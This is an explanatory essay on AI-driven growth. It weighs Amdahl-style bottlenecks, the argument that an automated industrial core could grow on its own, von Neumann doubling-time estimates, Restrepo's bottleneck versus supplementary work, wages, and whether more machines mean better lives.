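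In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by the human tasks, which means the returns on both are above 1. Otherwise, each round of progress yields less than the next round requires, because ideas get harder to find. An explosion can happen even if AI never takes over the last human task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

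Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the returns to efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw each input at random from its plausible range, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck. If σ were 0.3 instead of 0.61 and the other estimates stayed the same, the returns to capability would still be about 1.9. The disagreement about σ may therefore matter less for AI research than for the economy.

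The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws where this rate is slowest, compared with 85% of the fifth where it is fastest. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove 24%.

The 49% applies only to whether AI can replace researchers' thinking. Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments and for training new models. A laboratory with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for available chips to test their ideas.

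## Whether automated production can grow without the rest

A slow step limits an industry only if the industry needs what that step produces. A steelworks needs electricity but not haircuts, so it can double its output even if the number of haircuts stays the same. If machines could mine ore, smelt it and build more machines, that part of the economy might keep growing while hospitals and barbershops stayed the same size.

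The January 2026 essay *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* argues against Boaz Barak's ceiling of 1/(1 − x). In a pipeline, everything passes through every stage, so the narrowest stage limits the output of the whole. The essay instead describes the economy as a graph, a network of industries that buy from one another. A group of industries can grow quickly if it buys little from those that grow slowly.

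The essay's example is mining and manufacturing run by AI and robots, with the factories making new machines for both. This automated core would still buy a few things from outside, such as semiconductors and rare earths, and employ some engineers, lawyers and lobbyists. But robots don't need doctors or day care, so the core's growth wouldn't depend on AI replacing doctors or on San Francisco building housing.

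The author compares this with the industrial revolution, when factories and farms competed for workers. Harvesting machines freed people from farm work, and industry grew much faster than farming. This is good evidence that industries can grow at different rates, but weaker evidence that one can grow alone. Factory workers had to eat, so industry could take workers from the land only as each remaining farmer produced more food. In Amdahl's terms, farming was the slow step, and it had to speed up too. The essay's case depends more on the fact that robots don't eat than on this history.

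### Steel, concrete and copper wire

The commenter under the essay who defended Amdahl's law as a fair approximation thought industries depend on each other too much for any group of them to grow on its own. Nearly every industry uses steel, concrete and copper wire, or buys from an industry that does. To grow independently, an automated region in the Australian outback would have to make almost all of these basic goods about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. A region that could do this would have an economy as large and varied as a big country's, and Amdahl's law would apply inside it.

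Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, partly support this. The American tables for 2002 cover 417 industries. Steel mills supplied 100 of the others, and the average pair of industries was only four links apart. A link shows that one industry buys from another, but not how much. Another commenter objected that most of GDP depends on staples but does not come from producing them. Education, healthcare, tourism and shops are large industries, and a steel mill run by robots needs little from them. The first commenter agreed that a country making only staples would be very boring, with no fine cheese, wine or art.

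The essay concedes that Barak's ceiling holds at first, but argues that it would stop holding once AI could build and tune industrial machinery reliably enough for the core to make most of what it uses. It also predicts that the core would be far smaller than today's manufacturing, which mostly serves consumers.

### How large the automated sector could get

The disagreement comes down to two numbers: how much the automated sector buys from outside, and how much the outside economy can spare. Suppose the outside economy produces $100 of goods and services a year and can spare $10 of them. Out of every $100 of its own output, the automated sector spends $2 on outside inputs, and it can't replace them with anything it makes. At constant prices it can then grow until its output is $500, five times that of the outside economy. In general,

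largest relative size = share the outside economy can spare / outside share of the sector's costs

If the outside economy worked only for the automated sector, the limit would be 1/0.02, or 50, which is Amdahl's ceiling with s = 0.02. So Amdahl's law still applies in the graph argument, but to a part of the economy where s might be very small.

| Outside share of costs | Largest size if the outside economy can spare 10% |
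|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the outside economy |
| 10% | 1 time |
| 5% | 2 times |
| 2% | 5 times |
| 1% | 10 times |
| 0.2% | 50 times |

The $500 includes materials, such as steel, that the sector sells to itself. If these make up half its output, only $250 is left as finished machines and other goods.

Buying a tenth of everything the outside economy makes would probably push up its prices. Suppose outside inputs become 2.5 times as expensive relative to the sector's products, and the sector can't manage with fewer. They now cost $5 out of every $100, and the limit falls from five to two. The sector still makes as many machines at the limit as before, but the outside economy's output is now worth 2.5 times as much relative to those machines. If the sector used to reinvest $30 of every $100, it can now reinvest only $27, and if prices rose to 16 times their original level, it would have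 nothing left to reinvest. But higher prices also attract suppliers. If the outside economy spared 20% of its output as a result, the sector could make twice as many machines.

A sector that starts at a twentieth of the outside economy's size and doubles every year would be five times as large as the outside economy in less than seven years. To keep doubling after that, it would have to halve the share of its inputs that comes from outside every year. If that share stayed constant, the sector could grow only as fast as its outside suppliers.

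Averages can also hide the input that runs out first. If the sector needs 50 cents of advanced chips for every $100 of output, and chipmakers can spare only $1 worth, its output can't exceed $200, even if copper and legal advice are plentiful.

### An economy that doubles every year

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes away the outside share. He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, already exists. He argues that it could also run robots, since industrial arms have long been strong and precise enough and have lacked only a competent controller. He then asks how fast such an economy could copy itself.

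The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder applies this method to American input-output tables for 2017 and finds that a fully automated economy could double about once a year with no new technology. Today's economy reinvests much less, because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

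*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series of posts behind the essay, gives a doubling time of 1.2 years with factories running around the clock, more expensive mining and energy, and realistic construction delays. The doubling time rises to about 2.2 years if people consume part of the output. Machinery would also have to grow from 1.1% of American output today to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

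According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity would take about four years, because power stations need so much equipment and already make up a large part of the economy. The next doubling would take about two years.

These calculations are a good argument that factories could multiply that fast. They give little evidence about whether AI will be able to do all the work, which is the decisive question under Amdahl's law. Binder writes that if people still have to do the one task in 20 that machines can't, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is Amdahl's ceiling with s = 0.05, and it assumes that everyone moves into the remaining tasks. If only a tenth of the workforce did, because the rest stayed in hospitals, schools and shops, production could only double.

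Advanced chips could be another obstacle. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought they might be the main bottleneck because chipmaking is very complex and takes years to expand. The author replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that builders can compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry further. But an input that makes up a small share of cost can still limit growth if nothing can replace it. The author had not studied chips in detail and acknowledged that the calculation might miss a shortage within a broader industry.

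A factory without people needs to buy less. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* goes through the tables line by line and removes offices, staff lunches, payroll systems and drivers' cabs. Offices account for the largest saving. Without these purchases, the estimated doubling time falls from about twelve months to nine and a half. The paper removes only part of legal services, accounting and management consulting, because a firm run by AI still needs audits and has to decide where to invest. The author calls the estimate of how much of that work exists only to manage people a crude guess.

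### Restrepo's two kinds of work

The economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if some work never becomes automated. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes between two kinds of work:

- Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit.
- Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of the work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded.

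He suggests that bottleneck work may include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and national security. For supplementary work, he suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judging court cases and possibly academic economics.

The model assumes that computers can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, if they have enough computing power, though some kinds may take an enormous amount. It also assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

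Computers therefore eventually do all bottleneck work, although people may go on doing some of it alongside them. This includes tasks that people are relatively better at. If only people did such a task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using computers, however much computing power the task required.

Once computers do all the bottleneck work, growth depends on computing power. In the simplest case, where every kind of work is a bottleneck,

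output = A × (Q + H)

After full automation, output is A(H + Q), where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to do what people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. If Q and H are both 100 and Q rises to 10,000, output rises about 50-fold. Before full automation, people and computers depend on each other, so the gain is smaller. If each always earned half of all income, for example, the same hundredfold increase in computing would raise output only tenfold.

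Growth is faster if computers also do research, because better technology raises the output of every computer. Restrepo finds that output then grows at

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year. He concludes that there need not be a growth explosion, since that would take an explosion in computing power. But he takes the growth of computing power as given. If factories can double every year, as in Binder's calculation, they could also build computers faster and faster for a while, until growth reached the maximum that the machines allow.

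### What happens to wages

People in this economy earn what it would cost to have a computer do their work. In the example, their total pay is A × H, which stays the same while output grows 50-fold. Their share of income falls from 50% to about 1%, and nearly all the rest goes to the owners of computing power. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to automate those jobs, so nobody automates them.

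Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they weren't, a group of workers could cut themselves off, produce as people used to, and earn more. Particular groups can still lose, because the result only covers total wages. When a new program makes a worker's last remaining task automatable, the worker's pay falls at once to the cost of the computing that can do it. If a shortage of computing power delays automation, pay adjusts gradually.

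The argument also assumes that nothing else is scarce. Workers who cut themselves off would have to outbid buyers in an economy full of machines for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks AI would help expand the supply of such resources, which is more plausible for energy than for land in cities.

The long run may also be far away. The estimates he cites put the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world has enough to match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The capacity figure is from 2023 and out of date, but matching billions of people at those rates would still take an enormous increase. The long run would arrive sooner if programs needed far less computing than a brain.

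### Which human work is a bottleneck

Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than the everyday one. If the elasticity of substitution σ is constant, every kind of work counts as a bottleneck, even when σ is 2. At σ = 2, output in the haircut economy has no ceiling, but if the number of haircuts stays fixed while the number of programs keeps growing, the price of a haircut rises without limit. Haircuts are supplementary only if there is some price at which people would rather have something else, no matter how rich they get.

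This makes some of his examples doubtful. A string quartet can sell only so many front-row seats, and rich listeners might bid for them without limit. Restrepo answers that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI that knew them perfectly were available. Some people would, and for them no amount of computing is enough, which contradicts the model's first assumption. *What will be scarce?* cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to improve thin margins and then reversed course. The reversal suggests that some customers want people to serve them, but not that they would pay any price for it.

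Permits are a harder case for the graph argument. A robot can physically dig a mine without a permit, but the law may require officials to examine every mine and power line. Their work then grows in proportion to the number of projects, and the automated sector can't do it for them. This work could stop growth even if it cost almost nothing. Binder thinks such rules will slow automation but not stop it, because a state or country that permits the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. That is plausible for factories, which can move, but a copper mine has to be where the deposit is, even if people nearby object.

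### How self-sufficient factories are today

A factory in Japan where Fanuc makes robots is the closest thing to a machine that builds machines. Manufacturing Dive reports that the factory can run for a month with little human input and makes about 50 robots a day, or roughly 18,000 a year. A Philips razor factory in the Netherlands uses more than 120 robots and fewer than ten quality inspectors.

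Fully automated factories are still rare. Atkinson (2026) cites a forecast by the research company GlobalData that their number will grow from a handful to hundreds by 2030, but that they will still be a small part of world manufacturing. Quality Magazine reports that analysts expect at least one fully automated car assembly plant by 2030, in China or the United States. Gray's *Shining a Light on the Lack of Fully Automated Dark Factories* describes an IBM keyboard factory that was running without people in 2003. It closed because its robots couldn't handle changes in the product.

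One commenter on the graph essay had heard that Tesla had a similar problem getting robots to handle cloth and insulation. The author replied that designers can often avoid soft materials. Electric cars use rigid conductors in place of some wires, and refrigerator makers produce foam inside the cavity where they need it, so nobody has to handle a sheet of it. This is a fair answer for new products, but it means redesigning a great many of them.

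An empty factory floor is also weak evidence about the outside share. Fanuc's plant could have no workers and still depend on people who mine copper, make chips, drive lorries and repair power lines. The relevant share includes everything the whole supply chain pays for human work and for anything else it can't make. Labour still receives more than half of the income of American private business, so the share for mining and manufacturing together is probably closer to the top of the table than to 2%. That fits the author's concession that Barak's ceiling holds at first, but it isn't evidence that the share will stay high, because the factories above had much less capable AI than a future core would have.

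### More machines and better lives

Even if the automated sector grows without limit, people may not gain much. In the example, a sector at its $500 limit pays for its $10 of outside inputs with $10 of its own products. The other $490 stays in the sector as materials, new machines and whatever its owners choose to consume. The sector then produces five times as much as the outside economy, which is hardly richer unless the owners sell, give away or pay tax on more of that output.

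Binder counts physical output instead of GDP because prices would change too much for GDP to mean anything. He considers it irrelevant to the growth of machines whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. That is correct if the aim is to produce steel or weapons, but it matters to a family that needs a babysitter. He notes that robots could also provide care. If people insist on human carers, though, Baumol's cost disease makes care more expensive, and care becomes one of Jones and Tonetti's weak links. As in the example of the hairdressers and programmers who couldn't change jobs, if care used to take 30% of people's spending and σ is 0.5, having 100 times as many goods but no more care would make them only 3.26 times as well off.

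Housing combines both kinds of output. Suppose half the price of a city home is construction and half is land. If robots make construction 100 times cheaper and the price of land stays the same, the home costs about half as much as before. If richer buyers bid up the land, the home could cost more than before. Robots can also build on cheaper land, but a large house two hours from work is a poor substitute for a flat nearby.

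Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why the economy would keep doubling, since nobody wants to buy a car every other day. One reply was that the owners of the machines might want them for an arms race or to remake the world according to their ideology. Before then, ordinary demand could sustain several doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He calculates that if the economy reinvested half of its output, both the economy and the goods and services going to people would double every 20 months.
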